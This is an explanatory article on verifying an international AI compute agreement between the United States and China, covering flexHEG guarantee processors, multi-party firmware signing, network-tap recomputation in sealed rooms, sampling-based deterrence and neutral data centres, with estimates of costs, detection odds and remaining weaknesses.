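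### How the design is meant to treat both sides alike

Anyone could read the guarantee processor's circuits and firmware, which could build on existing open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Chinese engineers could therefore check the design themselves, whereas China's regulator relied on Nvidia's own description of the H20.

The device also would not report to any government by default. Dalrymple originally wanted the chips to enforce the rules so reliably that no authority needed to know who owned them or where they were. In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) said owners must be able to trust the device to keep their information confidential. He divided the technical task into six problems, some of which engineers had not solved.

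Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, think the original version is probably infeasible, at least at first. Early devices will have flaws, so inspectors will need to check for tampering, which requires a register of who owns the devices and where they are. Owners may also have to send certificates to show compliance. A government could require this by law, but in most configurations the chip itself would not force owners to report.

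### Two signatures and a refusal

The parties would change the rules by signing new firmware. The manufacturer would put each party's public key into the guarantee processor during assembly. The processor would check the signatures, ignore duplicates from the same party, and install the firmware only if k of the n authorised parties had signed. For an agreement between the United States and China, k and n might both be 2.

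An owner could still ignore an update that made the rules stricter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore suggests that each version should expire, perhaps after three months. A clock in the device would track the time, and the chip would lock if its owner had not installed a newer version before the deadline.

Suppose the current rules expire on 31 March. The United States proposes halving the training limit, and China refuses to sign. If they can't agree on another version by the deadline, every flexHEG chip in both countries stops. Either government can therefore shut down all the chips by not signing, even though neither can change the rules alone.

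This power is formally equal but may not be in practice. If the United States had 5 million chips in the system and China had 500,000, plus a large stock of Huawei chips outside it, a shutdown would hurt the United States far more. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state could secretly find a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

They suggest letting the parties extend the current rules with fewer signatures than they would need to adopt new ones. The table shows how this would work if new rules still needed the consent of every signatory.

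| Signatures needed for an extension | What happens if China refuses | How a party could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments | All chips lock when the rules expire | Either side could demand concessions for its signature |
| Either government | The United States can keep the old rules in force | Either side could secretly keep some chips on old rules |
| Two of three parties | The old rules continue if the third party agrees | Two parties could combine against the other |
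| None, because rules never expire | The old rules continue | Owners could ignore stricter rules and security fixes |

If only one signature were required, one government could secretly extend the old rules for chips in a hidden data centre after both sides had agreed to stricter ones, and those chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Inspectors could require each chip to attest which version it was running, but the government might claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. A sealed signing device could number everything it signed and reject conflicting versions, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

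The parties could also guarantee every chip a permanent minimum level of function, such as the ability to work in small clusters, so that a shutdown would do less damage. But if owners were entitled to keep the rules for this minimum forever, nobody could reliably fix a security hole in them.

### Automatic rules and case-by-case decisions

A limit of 10²⁶ operations is an automatic rule. It applies equally to every device with the same firmware, and nobody has to approve each job. Under a discretionary mechanism, an authority can treat one owner or device differently from another.

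Operating licences are the clearest example. Petrie and colleagues describe a licence required for general use as "effectively a remote off-switch", because the issuer can refuse to renew it. Even if both countries used identical open-source chips, the United States could disable China's chips and leave its own running if it issued all the licences.

Location limits can give the same power to whoever runs the servers. A chip might work only if it receives a quick reply from an approved server, in which case the server's operator could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. Anonymous messages would make it harder to single out a chip, and chips could accept replies from several states' servers. Even then, an operator with the only server near a data centre could disable the whole site.

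There are practical reasons for wanting this discretion. A chip can't detect whether someone looking for a software flaw intends to repair it or exploit it. If chips go missing, refusing to renew their licences would reassure the other side that nobody was using them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found kill switches in four of the eight proposals for international AI agreements it examined, and offline licensing in three.

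A multilateral licence would not remove the problem between two rivals. If either government's signature were enough, China could license its own chips even if the United States objected, so the licence would not restrain it. If both signatures were necessary, either country could disable the other's chips by refusing to sign. Some states might want that mutual veto.

Automatic rules that expire have some of the same effect, because every update also gives the chips permission to keep working. But a refusal to sign affects everyone under those rules. A signatory should still check that a proposed rule doesn't single out a type of chip used mainly by one country.

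### Checking compliance without enforcing it

Petrie and colleagues think the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is to use the devices for verification, perhaps with voluntary time-limited commitments, rather than to force updates. A chip would then show whether its owner had obeyed an agreed limit, but would not stop a job that exceeded it. No government could disable the chips through the agreed rules. The other side would have to respond to violations politically or by leaving the agreement.

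Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement that relies on verification alone to be more stable than one whose rules are enforced by the chips, provided that violations are detected quickly. If one state found a way around enforced rules, its rival's chips would still be restricted while the violator built up a lead. Under verification alone, the rival could respond at once.

They use a simple model to estimate when breaking an agreement would pay. Let W be the value of winning an AI race relative to keeping the agreement, p the chance that a race would end in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to break the agreement would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. A state has no reason to break the agreement if

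W × (1 − p) × q < 1

With W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the state would need at least a 74 per cent chance of winning for breaking the agreement to be worthwhile. If W were 2, about 56 per cent would be enough. These values are guesses, so the model can't predict what Washington or Beijing would do. But it does explain why deterring a state that cared greatly about dominance might require very fast detection.

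### From a published design to a finished device

The argument for flexHEGs assumes that an open design makes the finished device trustworthy. Publishing the design would help both sides find mistakes and suspicious choices in it. But it would not prove that the factory followed the design, and inspectors cannot rule out tampering in a finished modern chip without destroying it. A factory could secretly add a third public key whose private key the United States held. If the processor accepted any two valid signatures, Washington could then approve an update alone.

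The guarantee processor would be much simpler than an AI chip, but still complex. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as fast as one of the 192 main calculating units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, though they say a slower one might be enough. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, so one unit's proportional share would be about a billion, compared with a few thousand in the warhead detector's 6502 processor.

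One reply is to supervise production. Aarne and Petrie propose locking factory machines to the approved design, stationing representatives of each bloc on site and having a different organisation test the chips. Examiners would also test about one in a thousand finished devices and take detailed images of at least some of those. The chance of testing at least one altered device would be 63 per cent if 1,000 had been altered, but only 1 per cent if ten had.

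That may be adequate against secret training, which would need many altered chips, but not against theft, which might need only one. Distributing devices randomly would stop a spy from sending an altered one to a chosen laboratory, but a large laboratory might receive one anyway. If ten devices in a million were altered and a laboratory received 50,000 of the million at random, the chance of its getting at least one altered device would be about 40 per cent.

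Another reply is to keep the AI chip outside the trusted part. If the guarantee processor controls the chip's only network connection, hidden code in Nvidia's firmware can't send data directly over the network. The two sides could then focus on inspecting the guarantee processor and enclosure, and Nvidia would not have to reveal its whole chip design. This is one of the proposal's strongest ideas because it greatly reduces how much hardware the parties must trust.

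The AI chip could still hide information in permitted results, or stop working on a date set at the factory. The count of operations might also depend on the chip's own performance counters. Petrie and Aarne suggest building an early version into the network card, where it would miss some traffic between neighbouring chips. This version could read the AI chip's memory, but they warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings. Repeating calculations and measuring power would help detect false data, but this version would still have to rely on parts of the chip it was meant to check.

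Each side could also make its own guarantee processor and have the device compare the two processors' answers. A backdoor in one processor could not produce a false certificate unless the other gave the same answer. But if any mismatch locked the device, either side could disable it by making its own processor give wrong answers. With three processors the device could follow the majority, though the two sides would then need to agree on a third supplier. Both sides would also need to trust the comparison circuit and at least part of the enclosure.

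The guarantee processor could instead use programmable chips, whose logic the parties would load after manufacture. A factory would find it harder to plant a useful backdoor because the parties could arrange the same logic in many ways. They would still have to trust the blank chips and the equipment that loaded the logic.

The enclosure may be harder to trust than the processor, because engineers cannot prove mathematically that its physical defences work. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but do not know what that would cost per device. A costly attack might be impractical for 50,000 chips but worthwhile for one that held a valuable model.

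### Prototypes, money and time

In their 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measured an AI chip's power use at high resolution. The prototype did not test the harder part of the proposal, a processor that controls all of a chip's traffic. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still described the full system as a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cited a description of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

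Early funding was small compared with the estimated cost. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, including about $1.3 million for Earendil and $1.2 million for Amodo Design, both engineering companies, and $461,000 for TamperSec. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version for leading AI chips would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2 million to $10 million, but for a wider range of chip controls.

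Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They thought an outside team might deploy it in two to four years if the team could easily add the parts to existing equipment. Building the parts into new chips, and waiting for those chips to replace older ones in the most advanced AI work, would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a chip maker started in January 2027, the process would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Meanwhile, older chips would keep running with few or no guarantees.

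American export policy could provide an early market. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* presents the technology as a way to export chips widely while keeping "fine-grained guarantees about how these chips can be used". Petrie and colleagues also imagine early versions developing from export requirements and commercial security products. That may be the quickest way to gain experience, but American companies and officials would then shape the first devices before China had any say.

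The overview report acknowledges that nobody could fully trust this first generation, because it would have been produced without international scrutiny. Experts from both sides would later examine the design documents, take sample chips apart and oversee a new version. China would have good reason to insist that the early devices only verify compliance, so that it did not also give the United States a formal power to stop its chips.

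## Separate monitoring devices supplied by each side

The designers of flexHEGs hope that both sides will eventually trust the same device. Other researchers have given up on that goal and propose that each side bring its own simple monitoring devices, built at home. No finding would leave the data centre unless the devices agreed. Sandia's engineers had a similar plan for the seismic stations, with each party building its own signing device.

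The fullest account so far comes from Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes that each government colludes with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world. Cankaya published it as a working draft so that specialists would point out its mistakes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the main component, a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

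The approach monitors the cables, so neither side has to open, alter or trust an AI chip. The same method would therefore work for Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, including those already in use. Harack and colleagues had already suggested "digital perimeters", in which the parties draw a boundary around a group of chips and record a commitment to all the data that crosses it. Cankaya wants equipment that engineers can install within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the computers it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent.

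### Recording one request

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot in a Chinese data centre to translate a contract. China is the prover and the United States is the verifier. If the data centre were in Texas, the roles would be reversed and the verifier's devices would be Chinese.

The question arrives over the cables that carry customers' traffic. The data centre removes the internet encryption and sends the traffic through an American-made network tap, which copies it. The tap can't detect where the question begins or ends, because it receives only a stream of packets, the small pieces in which networks send data, mixed with file transfers and other customers' requests. It computes a hash of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to American officials, so the question and the translation stay in the building.

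The hashes leave through an optical fibre with a splitter that gives China the same signal the Americans receive. China also has its own copy of the traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the tap sent the right ones and nothing else. Each side keeps its own record of when the hashes arrive, because a time supplied by the tap could contain a hidden message.

China then stores the original traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which request. The Americans can test the list's entries later, so they don't have to trust it.

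Each hash has to cover enough text that the Americans can't guess it. If it covered a single word, they could hash every word in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. A standard commitment prevents this by hashing a random number along with the text, but a random number from the tap could carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues recommend covering at least ten tokens instead. Even if only 1,000 tokens were plausible at each point, ten tokens would allow 10³⁰ combinations. A specialised chip that tried 200 trillion a second would need more than 100 million years to try them all.

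The same paper estimates that a data centre with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out at most about 40 gigabytes of data a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. But the archive would hold a year of customers' conversations, so it would need protection from thieves as well as from the verifier.

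### Checking the request later

Months later, the Americans choose some hashes at random, and one of them covers the translation. They send their choice over a one-way fibre link to a sealed room inside the Chinese data centre. The link has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end, so nothing can be sent back along it. China delivers the original packets to the room, together with the model and the software settings it says it used.

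The room contains a small group of computers from each side. Each group puts the packets back together and checks that they match the hash. It then gives the same question to the same model and checks whether the same translation comes out. Finally, it applies the agreed rules, e.g. by checking whether the model is on a list of models that have passed a safety test. The groups compare their verdicts, and if they agree, a short result goes out to both governments. For a clean record, the result might be just the hashes that passed.

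Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect, so Cankaya's draft splits the work between an AI chip and a small device that the verifier trusts. The device gives the chip the model and the question but withholds the translation that China recorded. The chip produces its own translation, and the device compares the two. A rigged chip can't just copy the recorded translation, because it never receives it. When China checked the data centre in Texas, it could use Nvidia chips for the heavy computing and a simple Chinese device for the comparison.

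An academic project called TrustGuard built a prototype of a similarly small device, which checks the work of a more complex processor before any output leaves the machine. Its design is only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that engineers might be able to prove it correct mathematically.

China fails the check outright if it can't produce the original packets or if they don't match the hash. If the packets match but the model gives a different translation, the parties investigate. They also investigate if the two sides' computers produce different results, and in that case no result leaves the room.

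### How the parts answer each side's fears

The table sets out the main parts, with China as the prover and the United States as the verifier.

| Fear | Who has it | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The American tap sends out secrets | China | A splitter gives China the same signal, and China recomputes the hashes |
| The tap hides a message in the timing or form of the light | China | A Chinese relay receives the signal and sends it again on its own schedule |
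| The Chinese relay changes the hashes | United States | A second splitter returns the relayed signal to the American device |
| The sealed room sends secrets back to the Americans | China | The link that carries their choices works in one direction only |
| China alters its records after the event | United States | The altered records no longer match the hashes |
| China names a permitted model but ran another | United States | The permitted model gives a different answer |
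| One side's computers give a false verdict | Both | The other side's computers disagree |

The Americans also have to consider that the data centre's own traffic might contain hidden messages, as a treaty sensor's reports might. Packets contain some arbitrary numbers besides the customer's data. The gateway overwrites these arbitrary numbers with random ones that the two sides generate jointly, using commitments. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule.

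The only parts of this arrangement that both sides need to trust are the optical splitters and one-way links, not any digital processor. Manufacturers make the simplest kind of splitter by fusing two glass fibres together so that light passes from one into the other. An inspector can examine the join under a microscope, and the part has no circuits that could hide anything. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either side can demand one without notice and take it to a laboratory. Splitters are also cheap enough for inspectors to take many of them apart.

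An even split leaves each side with only half the light. It is uncertain whether splitting will work on the fastest links inside a data centre, and Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is studying the problem. The slower cables to the outside world are easier to tap.

Each side still has to build its own processors, but these can be modest. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13 per cent of its circuits. The data centre with 100,000 AI chips sends out at most about 320 gigabits a second. That programmable chip is American, so China would need a different one, but China could run several slower chips in parallel. America's lead in AI chips would matter far less here than it does for attestation.

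Unlike a plain splitter, the gateway receives and re-sends every packet, so it can also stop the traffic. If the United States supplied the gateway, it could take a Chinese data centre offline, at least briefly. China might want a spare cable under a joint seal to restore service, although breaking the seal would leave a gap in the records that China would have to explain.

### Deterrence by sampling

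The sealed room can recheck only a tiny share of a data centre's work. If 0.1 per cent of the centre's records break the rules, 3,000 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a data centre ten times as large doesn't need more checks.

| Random checks | 1% of records in breach | 0.1% in breach | 0.01% in breach |
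|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% | 95% |

These percentages can represent large numbers of requests. Cankaya's draft uses the example of 200,000 chips answering about 17 billion requests a day, of which one in a thousand is 17 million. If a government used a forbidden model for only 1,000 requests that day, 3,000 checks would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling therefore suits rules about what a data centre mostly does, such as which models it offers to the public, but is a poor way to catch somebody who needs an AI's help with a weapon only once.

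Repeated checks help if the violation continues. If 0.01 per cent of records were in breach, 3,000 checks a day would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them within ten days. The verifier can also go back to old hashes with better software, so a cheat also risks being caught by tests that don't exist yet.

Cankaya takes the theory of deterrence from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. They considered an opponent who would cheat but is afraid of being caught. Such an opponent holds back if

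chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would gain 10 from cheating and lose 20 if caught, a detection chance above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. This reasoning applies to a government that wants to stay in the agreement and keep its reputation, but not to one that is about to leave anyway.

### Whether the records are complete

A random check can't find a request that nobody recorded, so the percentages hold only if all the data going in and out passes through the tap and the verifier knows about every data centre.

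Even when every cable has a tap, somebody might get data out of the building by another route, such as a radio signal. The draft proposes physical barriers, filters and sensors to limit this. It describes a complete block as unrealistic, but holding hidden signals below about a kilobit a second as much more achievable. That limit would protect against the theft of a forbidden model, since a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send at that speed. A short answer from the model could still get out quickly.

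The tap also doesn't stop hidden computing inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues claim only that it would make the results hard to take out. To detect hidden computing, the verifier can compare the declared requests with the chips' capacity. If the requests account for 60 per cent of the chips' time, China would have to explain the rest. Additional taps between the chips would give more direct evidence but would have to handle far more traffic. The verifier could also fill a machine's memory with random data from time to time and check that it is all there, which leaves no room for a secret model. In an early test by Amodo, this reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched.

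Training across several data centres is also hard to monitor, because the links between them carry so much data. In comments on the online draft, Cankaya suggests copying the traffic on randomly chosen links, so the prover can't predict which ones the verifier will see.

Undeclared data centres are the most serious gap. One commenter objected that the proposal fails if a government and its companies can build sites the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, and left the problem out of the draft as more political than technical. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a plan for a US–China agreement, estimates that states could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The other 1.5 per cent may still be enough to matter. If a country had 5 million chips as fast as an H100, 75,000 would be missing. Running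 at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the training limit in the flexHEG example, in about 39 days.

### When a recomputed answer differs

The design works best if an honest rerun gives exactly the original answer. Computers don't guarantee this, because they round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the final total rounds to 101. AI chips do billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. Every later word may then differ too.

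The prover can deal with much of this by recording how it ran the calculations. Cankaya's draft lists the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, the way the chips divided the work and the number of requests they processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment when a model is answering customers. Using this information, Cankaya has exactly reproduced the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's results repeatable, and it reports little loss of speed.

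A commenter on the draft doubted that this would work across a whole data centre, since a single software component with unrepeatable results could make the check fail, and any update might introduce one. After Cankaya cited DeepSeek's work, the commenter accepted that it could work for answering requests, but not for training. Each step of training depends on the one before, so a verifier would need a lot of computing to rerun even a small piece. Cankaya suggests starting with the checks on models in use and auditing new models after training. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise thought current methods could probably prove which version of a model is running, which would be enough for an agreement that required testing before release.

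Inexact matches also weaken the protection against hidden messages, because any variation that the verifier tolerates could carry information. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, with 200,000 fully used chips, the variation left after existing checks could carry about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They call this by far the largest remaining weakness.

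*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* addresses the same problem. In that design the verifier also records commitments to the traffic and challenges random outputs, but it measures how well a permitted computation predicts each one. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output could contain. This puts a limit on the size of any leak and tolerates honest rounding errors better than a pass-or-fail test, though the two governments would still have to agree on how large a leak they could accept.

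### A fault or a breach

A mismatch may mean that the prover lied about the model, that a chip made an error, or that the checking software misjudged an unusual case. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every excuse would fail to deter cheating. In the example above, deterrence required a detection chance above 50 per cent. Suppose the checks find a mismatch 95 per cent of the time when the prover cheats, but the verifier can show that it was deliberate in only 40 per cent of those cases. The effective chance of detection is then 38 per cent, which is below the threshold.

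If one honest record in a thousand fails to match, 3,000 checks a day produce about three false alarms. A data centre with 0.1 per cent of its records in breach would produce about six alarms a day. An honest one would produce six or more on about one day in twelve, so six alarms in a single day prove little. Over a month, the honest data centre would produce about 90 alarms and the other about 180, a difference that luck could hardly explain. The verifier could rule out luck only if the parties had measured the normal error rate beforehand, on equipment they both watched.

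It is much easier to check whether a model is on an approved list than to judge whether an answer helped with fraud or a weapon, which takes interpretation. The draft would leave such cases to AI inspectors. Two commenters expected the inspectors to raise so many false alarms that the verifier would learn to ignore them. Cankaya had already acknowledged the problem of attributing mismatches but offered no procedure for it. Under the draft, the parties would agree in advance on a series of investigations, each more revealing than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

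Requiring the devices to agree would let a prover that had cheated block the result by programming its own devices to pass every record. If China were the prover, the American devices would report a breach, the Chinese ones would report none, and no result would leave the room. The United States would know that the devices had disagreed, but not which side's were wrong.

A third set of computers from a neutral party would help, and the draft recommends at least three sets with different suppliers and software. If only two of the three detected a breach, investigators would know where to look first. The parties should probably not let two sets outvote the third automatically, because the Crypto AG case showed that an intelligence service can own a supplier from a neutral country. If the United States secretly controlled the third set, a majority rule would let it produce a finding against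 China at will. It is safer to use the third set's results as evidence in an investigation and still require all three sets to agree before the room releases a finding.

Disagreements can leak secrets as well. The verifier's computers could be programmed to disagree, and each time the Americans would learn one bit from whether a result came out. At one such fault a day, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in less than nine months. If the agreement allowed only ten unexplained faults a year, leaking the key would take more than 25 years, but the parties would have to set that limit high enough to allow for real breakdowns.

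### Reliance on guards

The design replaces trust in chips with trust in buildings and the people who guard them. Somebody has to watch who enters the data centre, which machines they touch and whether anyone has moved a cable. The sealed room needs the strictest protection because the verifier's computers process the prover's models and customer records there. Cankaya's draft allows practically no leakage from the room, since even a few bits could matter. The room may need only three racks of computers, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

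However, every large data centre would need such a room, and something could go wrong in each one. Using fewer, shared rooms would mean moving secret data between buildings. The guards could also be spies, and China would remember that the CIA used the inspection teams in Iraq to spy. The draft suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other. That is sensible, but this kind of security is much older than the rest of the design and no better tested against a government with years to recruit a team member.

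Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. They let the prover show that a stated model produced a certain answer without revealing the model or the question, so the verifier needs no device near the secret data. The proofs are slow to produce. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. But the verifier could check only a random sample of requests. A hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. Larger models would take longer, and nobody has yet combined such proofs with an exact copy of the rounding in a real AI system. Cankaya therefore treats them as a second plan.

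### Tests so far

Parts of this design have been tested more than the complete system. The German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to record and time its traffic, and researchers have built devices that remove hidden messages from packets at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues write that their design still needs testing. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,600 times slower than one 100-gigabit cable. They expect a small demonstration to need a few engineers for a few months and fairly cheap parts.

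Amodo is building a separate monitoring device. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after 28 July 2026, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks on racks of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes, which should make its results more useful than a company's own demonstration. The article gives no results from either project.

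*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Amodo has also built a prototype of a simpler control, which limits how fast small groups of chips can exchange data. Training normally needs much faster connections than answering questions does, and the paper's experiments showed that such limits can separate the two. The control doesn't read or store data, so it should worry the prover less than a tap would, but it can't show which model is running.

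The anonymous developer of *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, writes that Amodo reviewed 17 pieces of engineering needed for taps and recomputation and found that only four were under way, while most of the others had not started or were behind schedule. The developer's figures add up to 18, not 17, so they are only a rough guide.

About 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley, California, on what to build first concluded that mainland China had essentially no researchers working on treaty verification for AI, Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The design depends on China building its own taps, relays and checking computers and attacking the American ones, and a Chinese team would need time to learn how to do both.

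## A data centre on neutral ground

The sealed room in Cankaya's design would stand inside the prover's data centre, so the prover would control the power supply and the land around it. Harack and colleagues would instead take the prover's records to a building that neither side owns. A third state or an international body would be in charge of this "neutral" data centre, and the United States and China would both check the building, the machines and the staff. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Several of Harack and colleagues' proposals depend on such a facility, so they consider its feasibility a major crux for AI verification.

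### Checking a training run

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model under a treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations, and the United States wants to confirm the size of the run. The neutral facility is in Singapore. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a verifier could check such a run by repeating small parts of it. Using the procedure of Harack and colleagues, the check would go roughly as follows:

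1. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the half-trained model. It gives the United States a cryptographic commitment to each copy, to the training data and to the settings.
2. American officials pick some stretches of the run at random. Couriers carry the encrypted records to Singapore on drives, and the decryption keys travel separately. Only one particular machine in the facility can use the keys.
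3. The United States brings the checking program, and Chinese engineers read it before it runs. If the Americans need to keep some test material secret, China can run its own tests on the hidden part.
4. The machine decrypts the records, confirms that they match the commitments, and repeats the chosen stretches of training. Each should end at the next saved copy, apart from small rounding differences.
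5. Both governments receive a yes or a no.
6. The staff erase the records while both sides watch.

The code review in the third step has precedents. Microsoft has let governments read its source code in tightly controlled rooms, and Huawei has done the same in Britain. In the fourth step, confidential computing would stop the staff from reading the records.

The company might have trained the model for months in secret and then declared only the last part of the run. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that every run start from random numbers generated from an agreed seed. The facility can generate the same numbers and confirm that the declared run began with an untrained model.

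The facility would have to be fairly large. If the company used 10,000 chips for 90 days and saved 1,000 copies, repeating 30 of the 1,000 stretches between them would take 1,000 similar chips 27 days. If a tenth of the stretches were false, the chance of missing them all would be about 4 per cent. If only one in a hundred were false, it would be 74 per cent.

Harack and colleagues also suggest locking the finished model with one key from each side until the check is over. The company could not use the model in the meantime, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate. But the United States could delay an honest competitor by withholding its key, and a delay of a few months could greatly reduce the value of a model that cost $150 million. A deadline for the American decision would help if missing it released the key automatically.

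The procedure can't check everything, partly because many AI systems search the internet as they work and the facility can't recreate the internet as it was on a given day. If a program can't judge an ambiguous case, the two sides might let a human assessor see part of the data. The assessor would report one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that observers could see from far outside the building.

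Nobody can erase an assessor's memory, however. Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years or, in extreme cases, isolating them for years. They expect isolation to be unworkable in most situations. Scher and Thiergart point out that if AI advances quickly, the secrets an inspector learns may be obsolete within months or a couple of years, so shorter isolation might be enough.

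### Erasing or destroying the machines

Data is easier to remove from computers than from people's memories, but deleting files is not enough. Main memory usually loses its contents within seconds or minutes of losing power, though cooling the chips can preserve the data longer. Many storage drives have spare areas that ordinary erasing misses. The safest routine would be to store only encrypted data on the drives, destroy the keys, and then shred the drives in front of both sides. The company would still have its original records in China.

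An attacker might break in before the staff could do any of this. Harack and colleagues therefore expect that each side might reserve the right to erase or even destroy every device in the facility that can store data, without asking the other. Beijing could send the order over a one-way link that lets no data out. Guards inside would need their own switch, because an attacker would probably cut the link first.

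A prover that expected to fail could also use this right to erase the machines and stop the check. The damage would be limited, because the United States would still have the commitments, so China could not bring different records next time. The agreement could treat an unexplained erasure as an unfinished check and require a repeat within a few weeks at a second site. The verifier might also erase the machines to avoid clearing a rival, so this rule should apply to both sides.

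### Three possible locations

A state can run a facility on foreign soil, as it does with an embassy. But the host decides which people and equipment may reach the site, can monitor signals leaving it, and can seize it by force.

| Location | Who could seize it | Who could most easily watch or tamper | If a party leaves the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover's territory | Prover | Prover, which could falsify results or steal the verifier's secret tests | The prover keeps the machines and any tests left on them |
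| Verifier's territory | Verifier | Verifier, which could copy the prover's models | The verifier keeps the machines and any models left on them |
| Third state | Host | Host, or a spy agency that the host helps or fails to notice | The host decides who gets the machines, unless someone has destroyed them |

The best location depends partly on whose secrets are more valuable. If China is showing that a military model obeys a simple published rule, it has much more to lose than the United States, and might reasonably insist on a site in China. If the American tests would themselves reveal how to make a weapon, both sides have a lot to lose. Harack and colleagues think a neutral state might be one of the best overall options for these checks.

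They also argue that the host would gain little or no diplomatic or military power, especially if several countries had such facilities and none could threaten to stop all the checks. This argument is fairly convincing about shutdowns but less so about spying, since Swiss intelligence used its knowledge of Crypto AG to read other countries' messages. A host might also depend on one side for trade or defence, and an election could end its neutrality.

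### Making it costly to leave

A neutral site could also house some of the computers each country uses for ordinary AI work. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to watch, and could check a model without moving it. A state that left the agreement would risk losing those computers. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two countries could gradually move more of their computing abroad, in step, to make their promises more credible.

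The share would have to be large to make much difference. If a state loses a share s of its computing when it leaves, a job that needs all its chips will take 1/(1 − s) times as long. Losing 10 per cent would lengthen a 100-day training run to 111 days, which might not deter a government that expected to win a race. Losing half would lengthen it to 200 days.

The two sides would also have to agree on whether moving chips in step means sending equal numbers or equal shares. Suppose the United States has 5 million chips and China has 500,000. If each sent 250,000 abroad, China would be risking half its computing and the United States only 5 per cent. If each sent half, the United States would have to place 2.5 million chips, worth about $75 billion at $30,000 each, in other countries. Congress would probably find that hard to accept.

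The agreement would also have to settle what happens to the chips if a state leaves. If the host returned them to that state, it would lose little by leaving. If the other side could take them, it might try to provoke its rival into leaving. Keeping them switched off would be safer. The right to destroy machines should cover only the rooms where the checks take place, because otherwise China could legally destroy $75 billion of American equipment.

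States would be least willing to send military computing abroad, so Harack and colleagues propose housing it in small data centres built in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container, and its owner would then hide it while sensors reported any tampering. But a rival could set off a minor earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the container's location from when its sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this risk, but Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

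### Neutral ground with American chips

The facility may be in Singapore, but its chips would probably come from Nvidia. Under the November export rule, shipping them there would require a licence from the US Commerce Department. Washington could therefore delay the opening or refuse to license replacement chips, without breaking into the facility or its systems.

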